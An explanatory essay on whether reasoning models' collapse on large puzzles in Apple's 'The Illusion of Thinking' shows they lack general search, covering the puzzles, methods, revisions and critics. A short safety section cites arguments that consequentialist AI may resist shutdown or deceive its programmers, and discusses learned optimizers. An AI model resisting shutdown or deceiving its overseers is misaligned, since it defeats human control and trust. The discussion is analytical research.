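# Whether the collapse of reasoning models on large puzzles shows that they lack general search

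## What general search is and why puzzles are used to test for it

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested several AI language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles of increasing size. Past a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to near zero, a drop now called collapse. Some readers concluded that the models have no general ability to search for solutions and only replay routines learned in training. Others blamed limits on answer length, faulty test items and accumulated small errors. The two camps often mean different things by "search".

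### Reasoning models

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it processes the text so far in one pass through its layers. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long stretch of intermediate text, called its written reasoning or chain of thought, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever tended to lead to a good result. In its chain of thought, a model may restate the problem, try an approach, write that something has gone wrong and start again. The Apple team tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all early reasoning models.

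Every reasoning model has an output limit, the most tokens it may write in one answer, and its written reasoning counts towards that limit. Shojaee and colleagues set the limit at 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. They also instructed the models to write out the complete list of moves for any candidate solution they explored while reasoning, so a long solution could count towards the limit more than once.

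### Search, and what makes it general

Search means finding a route to a goal by generating options, checking them against the goal and the rules, and backing out of those that fail. The standard description dates from the 1950s, when Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. They described a problem in terms of states (the positions it can be in) and operators (the moves that turn one state into another). Anderson (1993) characterises an operator by what must be true before it applies and by what it changes. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a disk can move only if it is on top of its peg and smaller than every disk on the destination peg, and the move changes the disk's location. The states and the legal moves between them make up the state space, and solving the problem means finding a path through it from the start to the goal.

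A searcher at some state lists the moves open to it, discards the illegal ones and follows one of the rest. If the path reaches a dead end or loops, the searcher backtracks, returning to an earlier state to try a different move. Paths multiply quickly, so any practical searcher also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for narrowing down which moves to try. The General Problem Solver had a built-in heuristic. It compared the current state with the goal and chose moves relevant to reducing the difference, according to UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*.

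General search is a single search ability that works for many kinds of problems and goals, as opposed to a separate learned routine for each. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth), describes a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. Wentworth cares most that the process can be retargeted, meaning that it returns a different plan when given a different goal. Retargeting also lets the process work on parts of its own problem. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle goes through somewhere like Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is a smaller problem of the same kind.

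He also warns against picturing search as generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones, because the options it considers may be fragments of plans. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts with the tightest constraint, usually the calendar, and chooses the store later. Search can also be general even though heuristics are specialised, because there are general ways to make them. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, a rough but usable hint about where to explore first.

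General search does not have to solve every problem. johnswentworth points out that solving even every problem that can be stated compactly would be computationally intractable. General search also covers only finding a plan. Execution, the ability to follow a known procedure step by step without error, is separate. For example, a person can understand long multiplication and still get a forty-digit product wrong.

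A further difficulty is that search happens inside a system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. On this definition, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system searches. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search that produced it. Likewise, a neural network may perform well without searching, because training has filled it with finely tuned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and the forum post *Searching for Search* argues that researchers do not yet know what "search" is beyond the familiar examples.

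Why expect training to produce such a thing at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Suppose a system faces N situations, each of which needs its own policy. Let P be the total effort that training spends on optimization, x the effort the trained system spends on each situation as it meets it, and f(x) what training must spend to build a system capable of x. Each situation then receives

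(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the share that training can devote to any one situation shrinks towards zero, while x does not shrink. Training on varied tasks therefore favours a system that does its own searching. Training on a narrow task such as tic-tac-toe need not produce one, because simple rules are enough for perfect play. johnswentworth adds that training tends to favour compact solutions, and one reusable search process is more compact than many special routines. Ivan Vendrov objected in a comment on the post that the usual training methods favour networks with small weights, which are not the same as networks with short descriptions, though the post did make him think search was more likely to emerge.

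### Where a reasoning model could search

One place a language model could search is inside a single pass of the network, the computation that produces one token. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that predicts the outcomes of potential plans and looks for one with the desired result, and a language model could in principle do this on a small scale. But a pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps the search could take. The search would also leave no trace in the text, so researchers would have to study the network's internals to detect it.

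Written reasoning gives a model much more room to search. The model can write down a move, read it back as input, work out that it breaks a rule, and write down another. The text serves as memory, and Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that an ability to store and recall intermediate results would make it easier for a learned system to run a complex optimization process. In a 2021 written dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, remarked that nobody could run the language model GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Having a model write longer reasoning is arguably a version of increasing its search depth.

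Lastly, a model with access to a computer can write and run a program that does the searching. The Tower of Hanoi doesn't require search, since a few lines of code can carry out the known procedure without errors. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, observe that language models can easily write code for such repetitive tasks. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools because, they argue, standard solutions to their puzzles probably appear in the training data, so working code would reveal little about reasoning. They compare the ban to a teacher who has students do integrals by hand although software could do them instantly. The ban is reasonable for testing what the network can do unaided, but if the question is what an AI system can accomplish in the world, search in a program counts as much as search anywhere else.

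### Two small puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they could enlarge them step by step without changing the logic, the puzzles needed no knowledge beyond the stated rules, and a simulator could check solutions move by move. They also distrusted mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the newer one, which suggests that the older questions had leaked into training data. Classic puzzles probably have the same problem. The textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving* uses both River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi as stock examples, as do many other sources.

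The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, largest at the bottom. The solver must bring the whole stack to the third peg, moving one disk at a time, always the top disk of its stack, and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks this takes seven moves:

1. Smallest disk to the third peg.
2. Middle disk to the second peg.
3. Smallest disk to the second peg.
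4. Largest disk to the third peg.
5. Smallest disk to the first peg.
6. Middle disk to the third peg.
7. Smallest disk to the third peg.

The largest disk can move only when all the others are on the spare peg. To move n disks, the solver therefore moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top. The smallest number of moves, h(n), is then 2h(n − 1) + 1, with h(1) = 1, and MathWorld gives the solution, h(n) = 2^n − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. This minimum is the solution length, which Shojaee and colleagues call compositional depth. The state space grows even faster because each disk can be on any of three pegs, which gives 27 positions for three disks and 59,049 for ten.

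A solver who knows the trick can handle that growth without searching. NUI Maynooth's *Towers of Hanoi 1* gives one version, which treats the pegs as if they were arranged in a triangle. On odd-numbered moves, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg round, always in the same direction. On even-numbered moves, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The direction is set by the first move, which takes the smallest disk to the target peg if the number of disks is odd, as in the seven moves above, and to the spare peg if it is even. The solver never has to weigh one option against another. Someone who knows this rule only has to execute 1,023 moves without a mistake to solve a ten-disk puzzle, while someone who doesn't know it has to search or work the rule out.

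In River Crossing, three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless his own agent is there too. (The puzzle is medieval, and in older versions the pairs are husbands and wives.) The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. Below, a1 is the first actor, A1 is his agent, and so on.

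| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 a1 → | A2 a2 A3 a3 | A1 a1 |
| 2 | ← A1 | A1 A2 a2 A3 a3 | a1 |
| 3 | a2 a3 → | A1 A2 A3 | a1 a2 a3 |
| 4 | ← a1 | A1 a1 A2 A3 | a2 a3 |
| 5 | A2 A3 → | A1 a1 | A2 a2 A3 a3 |
| 6 | ← A2 a2 | A1 a1 A2 a2 | A3 a3 |
| 7 | A1 A2 → | a1 a2 | A1 A2 A3 a3 |
| 8 | ← a3 | a1 a2 a3 | A1 A2 A3 |
| 9 | a1 a3 → | a2 | A1 a1 A2 A3 a3 |
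| 10 | ← A2 | A2 a2 | A1 a1 A3 a3 |
| 11 | A2 a2 → | nobody | everyone |

The state space is tiny. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, make at most 2^7 = 128 positions, and only 44 of those keep every actor safe. Yet a solver who does not already know the answer has to try moves and reject some of them. There are 21 ways to fill the boat for the first crossing, and 12 of them break the rule immediately. For example, an agent who crosses alone leaves his actor with the other two agents. Before the sixth crossing, four people are on the far bank. The natural heuristic is to send back as few as possible, but sending back any one person breaks the rule. Two must return, which appears to undo progress, so a solver that only makes moves that bring it closer to the goal gets stuck there.

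So 11 crossings may require more search than 1,023 disk moves. But a model that has memorised the table above doesn't need to search to solve River Crossing either. Whether a puzzle tests search depends on what the solver already knows, and outsiders can seldom be sure what a language model knows.

### Why AI safety researchers care

One argument for expecting dangerous AI depends on general search. *Consequentialist cognition*, a page from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes consequentialist reasoning as choosing policies because they are predicted to lead to preferred outcomes. General search is the part of this reasoning that finds a plan for reaching a wanted outcome. The page traces many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving programmers, to some degree of consequentialism combined with some grasp of the relevant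 domain. It also suggests that an AI may have to reason this way to be useful enough to matter. Yudkowsky defended a similar view in the 2021 dialogue. He argued that hard problems are fundamentally searches for states that lead to high-scoring results, and that a system that learns to solve them in a deep way will have learned something that carries over to other goals. Ngo thought it plausible that AI could become far better than people at mathematics or at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to pursue goals in it. If reasoning models solve difficult problems without general search, that is evidence against Yudkowsky's view, at least for systems of this kind.

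### From collapse to "no general search"

The dialogue even contains a sketch of the test. Trying to pin down what Ngo meant by a "shallow" understanding, Yudkowsky suggested a system that has memorised many patterns from a large dataset, and that one could check this by giving it an example mildly outside the dataset and watching it fail. Roughly so, Ngo answered. A Tower of Hanoi with a few more disks than usual looks like such an example. Spelled out, the inference from the collapse goes like this:

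1. A model's accuracy on a puzzle is high at small sizes and near zero past some larger size.
2. The test was fair. The larger puzzles had solutions, and the output limit left room to find them and write them down.
3. The model failed because it did not find a solution. It did not find one and then slip while carrying it out.
4. A model that searched would have found one, because the rules and the goal stay the same as the puzzle grows. So the model was not searching, and its successes on small puzzles came from learned routines.
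5. A general ability to search would work on these puzzles as it does on others. So the model has no general search.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". They also acknowledge that puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, and report that the models have trouble executing solutions as well as finding them. The full inference from collapse on large puzzles to a lack of general search goes beyond what they wrote.

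Every step of the argument after the first can be disputed. Critics of the study have mostly questioned the fairness of the test and the assumption that the models failed because they couldn't find solutions. The Tower of Hanoi gives that assumption little support, because a known rule supplies every move. River Crossing supports it better, because its solutions are short and leave fewer chances for mistakes. The claim that a searching model would have succeeded is also doubtful, because a model that can search 27 positions may run out of tokens while searching 59,049.

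The final step depends on how consistent a general ability should be across tasks. Reasoning models succeed on some hard tasks and fail on others that look easier. In the Apple study, they got through Tower of Hanoi solutions of about a hundred moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 crossings. One can take the failure as proof that nothing general lies behind the successes, or equally take the successes as proof of a general ability and the failure as a gap in it.

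## What Apple's study did and found

Before turning to puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used mathematics tests to compare reasoning models with standard models, which answer without first writing out long reasoning. They gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, so the standard models, which write shorter answers, got more attempts. The standard models did about as well as the reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell behind on the 2024 AIME and further behind on the 2025 AIME. The team could not tell whether the gap arose because the later tests were harder and written reasoning helped, or because of the suspected leak of older questions into the training data.

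The team revised the June paper in November 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

### The four puzzles

Besides the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, the study used Checker Jumping and Blocks World.

In Checker Jumping, n red checkers stand at the left end of a row and n blue ones at the right end, with one empty square between them. The two colours have to swap places. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into an adjacent empty square or jump over a single checker of the other colour to reach it. With one checker of each colour, the red one slides, the blue one jumps over it, and the red one slides again.

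With n checkers a side, the checker puzzle takes n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1, which is 24 for four a side. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, and each pair takes one jump, so there are n² jumps. Each of the 2n checkers has to travel n + 1 squares, for a total of 2n(n + 1). The jumps cover 2n² of those squares, and the other 2n take one slide each. No checker can move backwards, so a wrong move can't be undone. With two checkers a side, sliding both reds one square forward at the start leaves the solver stuck. The Tower of Hanoi has no such dead ends, because a player can always undo a move.

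In Blocks World, the task is to rearrange stacks of labelled blocks to match a goal layout in as few moves as possible. Only the top block of a stack can move, either onto another stack or into an empty place.

| Puzzle | What n counts | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^n − 1 moves | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves), depending on the model |
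| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly linear in n | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear in n | about 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

"Roughly linear" is a loose description of how the solution length grows in River Crossing. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. With the larger boat, four pairs can cross in nine trips, two fewer than three pairs need with the smaller one.

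### Models, prompts and scoring

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the standard model from which DeepSeek built R1. Anthropic and DeepSeek let users read their models' written reasoning, but OpenAI did not. The team added OpenAI's o3-mini, at two effort settings, for comparisons that needed only final answers, and also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

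These models date from early 2025 or shortly before and are now several generations old, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where a current model would fail.

Each prompt included the rules, a short worked example in the required format, and a request for the complete list of moves. In River Crossing, the example was a full and correct solution for two pairs.

A simulator then played the model's answer move by move. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked that the pegs existed, that the source peg held a disk, that the disk named in the move was on top, and that this disk would not land on a smaller one. After the last move, it compared the position with the goal. A Tower of Hanoi answer could be longer than the minimum and still pass, but a single illegal move failed the whole answer. A model that made 254 correct moves on eight disks and then an illegal one scored the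 same as a model whose first move was illegal.

The team analysed 25 answers per model at each size, after filtering out answers that did not follow the format. That is enough to detect a collapse but too few to measure a low success rate, since a model that solves 11 per cent of puzzles will still get 25 wrong in a row about one time in twenty. The number of answers also seems to have varied, because 25 answers can only produce accuracies in multiples of 4 per cent, and the reported figures for R1 include 18.2 and 44.1 per cent.

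### Accuracy as the puzzles grow

Shojaee and colleagues divide the results into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached that point at a somewhat larger size. The team also measured the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, again with equal token budgets for both kinds of model. More attempts did not help either kind on the hard puzzles.

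The paper draws the boundaries between the regimes from the models' results, so they differ by puzzle. The models easily solve Tower of Hanoi with three disks but already fail at River Crossing with three actor–agent pairs.

In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks. R1 still solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. The drop is steep, but each extra disk also roughly doubles the length of the solution. R1 declined more gradually in Blocks World, so "collapse" describes that result less well. Its accuracy was already down to 44.1 per cent at four blocks, but it did not collapse until thirty.

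Within each type of puzzle, accuracy fell as the solution got longer, but the number of moves alone did not explain the differences in accuracy between types. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around a hundred moves, yet consistently failed River Crossing puzzles that take about ten.

### Shorter reasoning near the collapse

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then wrote less as the puzzles grew, although they were well below the output limit of 64,000 tokens. This decline began at a different puzzle size for each model.

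Shojaee and colleagues call this a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales. Their token counts show that the models stopped before using up their budget, which rules out the simplest explanation, that every model reasons until it runs out of tokens. But the counts don't show why the models stopped. A model may stop early because it has lost track of the puzzle, or because it has worked out the procedure and avoids writing out a thousand moves.

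### Where the first mistake comes

Because pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show where an answer went wrong, the team also recorded the first illegal move in each failed answer. In Tower of Hanoi, the first mistake typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. In River Crossing with three pairs, Claude's answers were valid only up to about the fourth of the 11 crossings.

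The natural heuristic for River Crossing fails at the sixth crossing, but Claude typically broke a rule before it got that far. A solver that checked each position properly might get stuck or go round in circles, but it would not make an illegal move such as putting an actor beside someone else's agent. Apple's researchers suggest that the models may have a limited ability to check constraints while planning.

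The researchers put more emphasis on a second pattern. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, yet got through more than 100 moves with ten. The opening should not be harder with twelve disks, because the first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are exactly the shortest ten-disk solution. The solver has to move the ten smallest disks to the third peg before touching the eleventh. A model that fails at move 40 with twelve disks has therefore failed at something it can do with ten.

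Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently at different scales, because the first mistake sometimes comes earlier in puzzles with more disks. Because this happens only sometimes, it is weaker evidence for their conclusion. A model that slips at random at a steady rate will make its first mistake early in some answers and late in others, whatever the number of disks, so an unlucky run on twelve disks will go wrong earlier than a lucky run on ten. The average position of the first mistake at each size would be better evidence than the extremes.

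On average, the reasoning models got further into a solution before their first mistake than the standard models did, but their results varied more. At sizes where both had collapsed, such as eight or more disks, a standard model occasionally got further. Apple's researchers think this suggests that the failures do not come merely from too little room or computation.

### Supplying the algorithm

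In another experiment, the team added a solution procedure to the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was pseudocode for the recursive method, which first moves all but the largest disk aside. The team also told the model to keep track of the top disk on each peg and said it could use the algorithm as a scratchpad.

Shojaee and colleagues had expected that giving the models the algorithm would help, since devising a solution should take far more computation than following one. But accuracy did not improve, and the collapse came at roughly the same puzzle size as without it.

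The researchers got much the same result with Checker Jumping, but the pseudocode for that puzzle was a search procedure. It tried each possible red or blue move and backtracked when a line of moves failed. A model following the Tower of Hanoi procedure never has to choose between moves, whereas a model following the Checker Jumping procedure has to carry out the search step by step, including all its dead ends. The researchers describe both tasks as needing only execution, which is true of Checker Jumping only if carrying out a search counts as execution.

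### Right and wrong solutions in the written reasoning

Models had to list the moves of every candidate solution, so the team could extract the candidates from the reasoning. They did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, on all four puzzles. They checked each candidate with the simulator and recorded its position in the reasoning as a fraction of the total length.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to write incorrect ones, which researchers call overthinking. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it wrote incorrect solutions first and a correct one later. Past the point of collapse, its reasoning contained no correct solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi, the share of correct solutions fell or fluctuated as the reasoning went on with one to three disks, rose slightly with four to seven, and stayed near zero with eight or more.

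The middle pattern is the most relevant to the question of search, since a model that proposes a solution, drops it, and arrives at a better one is doing at least something like generating and testing. The analysis cannot show how Claude got from one solution to the next, because it scores only complete solutions and leaves out the partial attempts between them. As johnswentworth warned, a searcher may work with fragments of plans, so a model could do most of its searching without ever writing down a complete list of moves, despite the instruction to do so.

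The team's way of counting candidates on easy puzzles also builds in some decline in accuracy over the course of the reasoning. If Claude repeated a solution, they kept only the first appearance. So if it finds the right answer to a two-disk puzzle and then confirms it five times, those confirmations drop out of the data, while anything else it writes down counts as a new candidate, probably a wrong one.

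One of the traces that Shojaee and colleagues reproduce fits this description. Given two disks, Claude found the three-move solution at once, then went over it six more times. Part of its hesitation concerned a possible typo, because the goal line it quoted left out the larger disk. So some of the apparent overthinking may have been a reasonable reaction to a badly formatted prompt.

Another trace, from River Crossing with two pairs, is harder to excuse, since the prompt already contained the solution for that size. Claude tried the first two moves of that solution, sending the second actor over with his agent and bringing the agent back. It then abandoned this plan because, it wrote, the first actor was now with the second agent and without his own, although his own agent was on the same bank. After several such false alarms, Claude settled on a plan whose third crossing does leave the first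 actor on the far bank with the second agent while his own agent is still on the near one. Claude did not flag this violation and declared the plan correct.

This is a single trace, chosen as an illustration, but it does show the outline of a search. Claude lists options, tests them against the rule and backs out of those that seem to fail. The test is faulty, however. It rejects a good option and accepts a bad one, and more searching will not help a solver that cannot reliably check the rules.

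The authors also report that when Claude failed, it often fixated on an early wrong answer and wasted the rest of its token budget. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with their finding that models near the collapse stopped with much of their budget unused. Both may be true for different puzzles or puzzle sizes, but they suggest different faults.

### What the authors conclude

Shojaee and colleagues tested a handful of models on four puzzles, but their claims go considerably further than those measurements. In their conclusion, they write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and they describe the drop in reasoning length as an inherent limit. None of the experiments tests whether a barrier is fundamental. Showing that would require finding the same collapse at about the same sizes in later and better-trained models, or giving a reason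 why this way of training must produce it, and the study does neither. "Generalizable" is also a claim about many kinds of task, and the researchers acknowledge in their list of limitations that puzzles may not represent real-world problems or ones that depend on knowledge.

Apple's researchers list two other limitations. They used most of the models through the developers' APIs, so they could not examine the networks' internal states. Their method of checking every step also relies on the exact rules of puzzles, which less structured problems lack.

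The caveat most relevant to general search concerns training data. Claude can manage 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but not 11 in River Crossing. Apple's researchers suggest that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models may rarely have encountered or memorised them during training. If this is right, the gap reflects familiarity, and neither the success on the Tower of Hanoi nor the failure on River Crossing is good evidence of whether the models can search. But this explanation is a conjecture from the results, because the researchers did not have the closed models' training data, and a count of web pages would be only a rough substitute.

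Apple's researchers consider another explanation, that River Crossing offers more options at each step. They reply that, at these sizes, a solver would have to search a vastly smaller space to find an 11-crossing solution than to find a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. They are right if the space is measured by the number of positions, since River Crossing with three pairs has 44 safe positions and Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 6,561. But the comparison matters only for a solver that searches in both puzzles, and a model that knows the rule for moving the disks does not search in Tower of Hanoi.

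### What the revision changed

The November version differs from the earlier text in several places, some of them prompted by criticism:

- The team dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, because of concerns that the full list of moves would not fit within the models' limits.
- They dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Those puzzles have no solution with a boat for three, as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a critical reply to the study, pointed out, and the original scoring had counted them as failures. The revised paper puts it more gently, saying that six pairs call for a boat for four and that this changes the structure of the puzzle.
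- They added an appendix answering their critics, together with new experiments, including the Checker Jumping test with a supplied algorithm and runs of R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens switched off.
- The example of earlier failure on a larger puzzle used to compare 15 disks with 8. With the largest puzzles gone, it became 12 against 10.
- The earlier text reported that reasoning got shorter past a certain size as a consistent pattern in all three main reasoning models. The revision calls it a common pattern across most experiments.
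- A new passage says that the measure of complexity is meant mostly for tracking a model within one puzzle, and not for comparing puzzles with each other.

The abstract also changed. Shojaee and colleagues first wrote that their findings raised "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", and Apple's web page for the paper kept that wording. The NeurIPS abstract omits both "crucial" and "true".

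The dropped puzzles were all larger than the ones on which accuracy first collapsed. Dropping them removes the impossible puzzles and those that required the longest answers, but the failures at seven or eight disks and at three pairs remain.

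## The case that the collapse shows general search is missing

The claim that Apple's results show something missing from language models comes largely from two critics. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for decades that neural networks cope badly with anything outside the range of their training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in planning algorithms at Arizona State University, thinks that language models retrieve and adapt solutions rather than search for them as a planner would. Neither puts his case in terms of "general search", but if either is right, a model that solves a small puzzle has usually done so without searching for the answer.

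### Marcus and the edge of the training data

Marcus called the Apple paper "pretty devastating" in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (June 2025) and read it as a new case of a failure he had first described in 1998. He argues that a neural network generalises to new cases that resemble its training data and tends to break down on cases that don't. In his early experiments, a small network with one hidden layer learned to copy even numbers written in binary. It could copy other even numbers but failed on odd ones, because the last digit had always been 0 in training. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described the general fault as approximating a function without learning it.

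Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a similar case about large language models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested models such as GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic programming problem, and accuracy fell towards zero as the number of steps grew. They argued that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they met in training, without a systematic procedure for the whole. Those models had no special training in long written reasoning. Later models with that training get further before they fail, but Apple found the same kind of decline in them.

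Marcus warns that this pattern makes small tests misleading. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with four or six disks seems to have a general solution, but at eight disks it turns out not to have one. He adds that a program solved the puzzle in 1957 and that first-year students routinely write such programs.

He acknowledges that many people also fail at eight disks, which weakens the argument. He replies that we build computers to do what people do unreliably, and that people fail for lack of memory, which should not be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it. This is a reasonable point about reliability, but it gives less support to the claim about search, since a person who slips on move 90 may still be able to search perfectly well. The gigabytes are also mostly irrelevant, because a model's record of the puzzle is largely the text it has written so far.

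Later that month, Marcus answered the paper's critics in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. His best point is that output limits cannot explain the failures at eight disks, because the solution takes only 255 moves, which fit easily. Some critics had objected that models can solve the puzzles by writing code. He replied that code is the kind of symbolic machinery he wants added to neural networks, and that Apple was testing how well the models explore a space of solutions unaided, by reasoning and backtracking. He granted that bigger models might do better, but argued that outsiders could not tell whether such a model had improved in general or had trained on that particular problem.

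### Kambhampati's account of retrieval

Kambhampati points out that during reinforcement learning, a separate program checks a reasoning model's answers but not the written reasoning before them. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) conclude that this reasoning need not be a record of how the model got its answer, even if it looks like someone's scratch work.

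They describe this training as moving the "test" half of generate-and-test into the generator. The checking program throws out bad answers during training, so the finished model makes better initial guesses. On this view, most of the search happened before the user typed a question, much as the designer of Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap did the search before the cap was made.

In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati calls what the finished model does "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The model, he says, draws on the many worked solutions in its training data and pieces together something plausible. Its written reasoning helps only by making a good answer more likely to come next, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. He doubts that a language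 model would describe its steps truthfully before giving a solution, because the way these models learn makes that much harder than guessing the solution.

Experiments in his laboratory give this some support. When the team replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model trained only on valid reasoning sometimes wrote invalid reasoning followed by a correct solution, according to Quanta Magazine.

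These results make written reasoning poor evidence that a model searches. They aren't evidence against search either, because a model could be searching in a way that doesn't appear in its text. Kambhampati and colleagues object only to treating the text as a way for users to see how the model reasons, and they leave open how the text helps the model.

Kambhampati explains the collapse by arguing that each model has an "inference horizon", a limit on how far its training lets it follow a chain of steps, and that Apple's puzzles exceeded it. In a message quoted by Marcus, Kambhampati said that the models learn "to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm over increasing inference lengths". Such an approximation can be nearly perfect for a solution of 31 moves but useless for one of 511.

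Four arguments connect the collapse to a lack of search. Each has implications for how a model would do on a puzzle invented after its training ended. Such a puzzle would be a better test than the Tower of Hanoi.

### Supplying the procedure

1. Finding a solution takes much more work than following a procedure that someone supplies.
2. If a model fails because the search has grown too large, it should get further once it has the procedure.
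3. Models with the Tower of Hanoi procedure in their prompt collapsed at about the same size as models without it.
4. So the size of the search was not what stopped them.

This conclusion does not help the sceptics much, because if the models would have failed anyway while carrying out the moves, their failure is weak evidence about whether they can search.

Iman Mirzadeh, co-lead author on the Apple paper, drew a stronger conclusion in a message to Marcus. He wrote that the models only had to follow the steps and still failed, and that, judging by what the team saw in their reasoning, "their process is not logical and intelligent". One way to fill in the argument is that searching is itself a procedure, with steps to carry out and keep track of, so a system that loses its place in a procedure it has in front of it will also lose its place in a search. That is a good reason to doubt that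 these models could search for long, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could search at all, since they followed the procedure for dozens of moves before making a mistake.

The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd choice for this experiment, because the procedure had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so supplying it again was unlikely to help. If Mirzadeh is right, a model given the procedure for a puzzle it had never seen would still fail at about the same puzzle size as it would without the procedure. If the model's only trouble was finding the solution, it would get much further with the procedure.

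### Eleven crossings and 255 moves

1. Other things being equal, a searcher finds a puzzle easier when it has fewer positions.
2. River Crossing with three pairs has far fewer positions than the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.
3. DeepSeek-R1 solved some of the eight-disk puzzles, but the models consistently failed River Crossing with three pairs.
4. So they were not solving both puzzles by search.

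The case for missing search has to rest on River Crossing, because a model that knows the trick can solve the Tower of Hanoi without searching. For River Crossing, the case is fairly strong. The puzzle has 44 safe positions and never more than 21 ways to load the boat, so a solver could try every load from every position in at most 44 × 21 = 924 checks. The limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 69 tokens per check, so a model had room to try every option systematically.

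Claude may have been searching but misjudging the rule about actors and agents, which would fit its illegal moves. A sceptic will reply that testing options against the rules is part of searching, so a solver that can't do it can't search. That seems right for this puzzle. But Claude may only have trouble with one awkward rule about who is with whom, which would be weak evidence that it lacks general search.

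New puzzles with equally simple rules could settle this. One could have 50 positions and another 5,000, with no known trick for either. A model that searches should do clearly better on the smaller puzzle, whereas the sceptics should expect the number of positions to make little difference.

### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

1. A larger puzzle gives a searcher more options to examine, so it works longer, until it runs out of room.
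2. The length of a model's written reasoning shows how much work it is doing.
3. Near the collapse, the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, though they had plenty of room left.
4. So at those sizes they were not searching, or had stopped.

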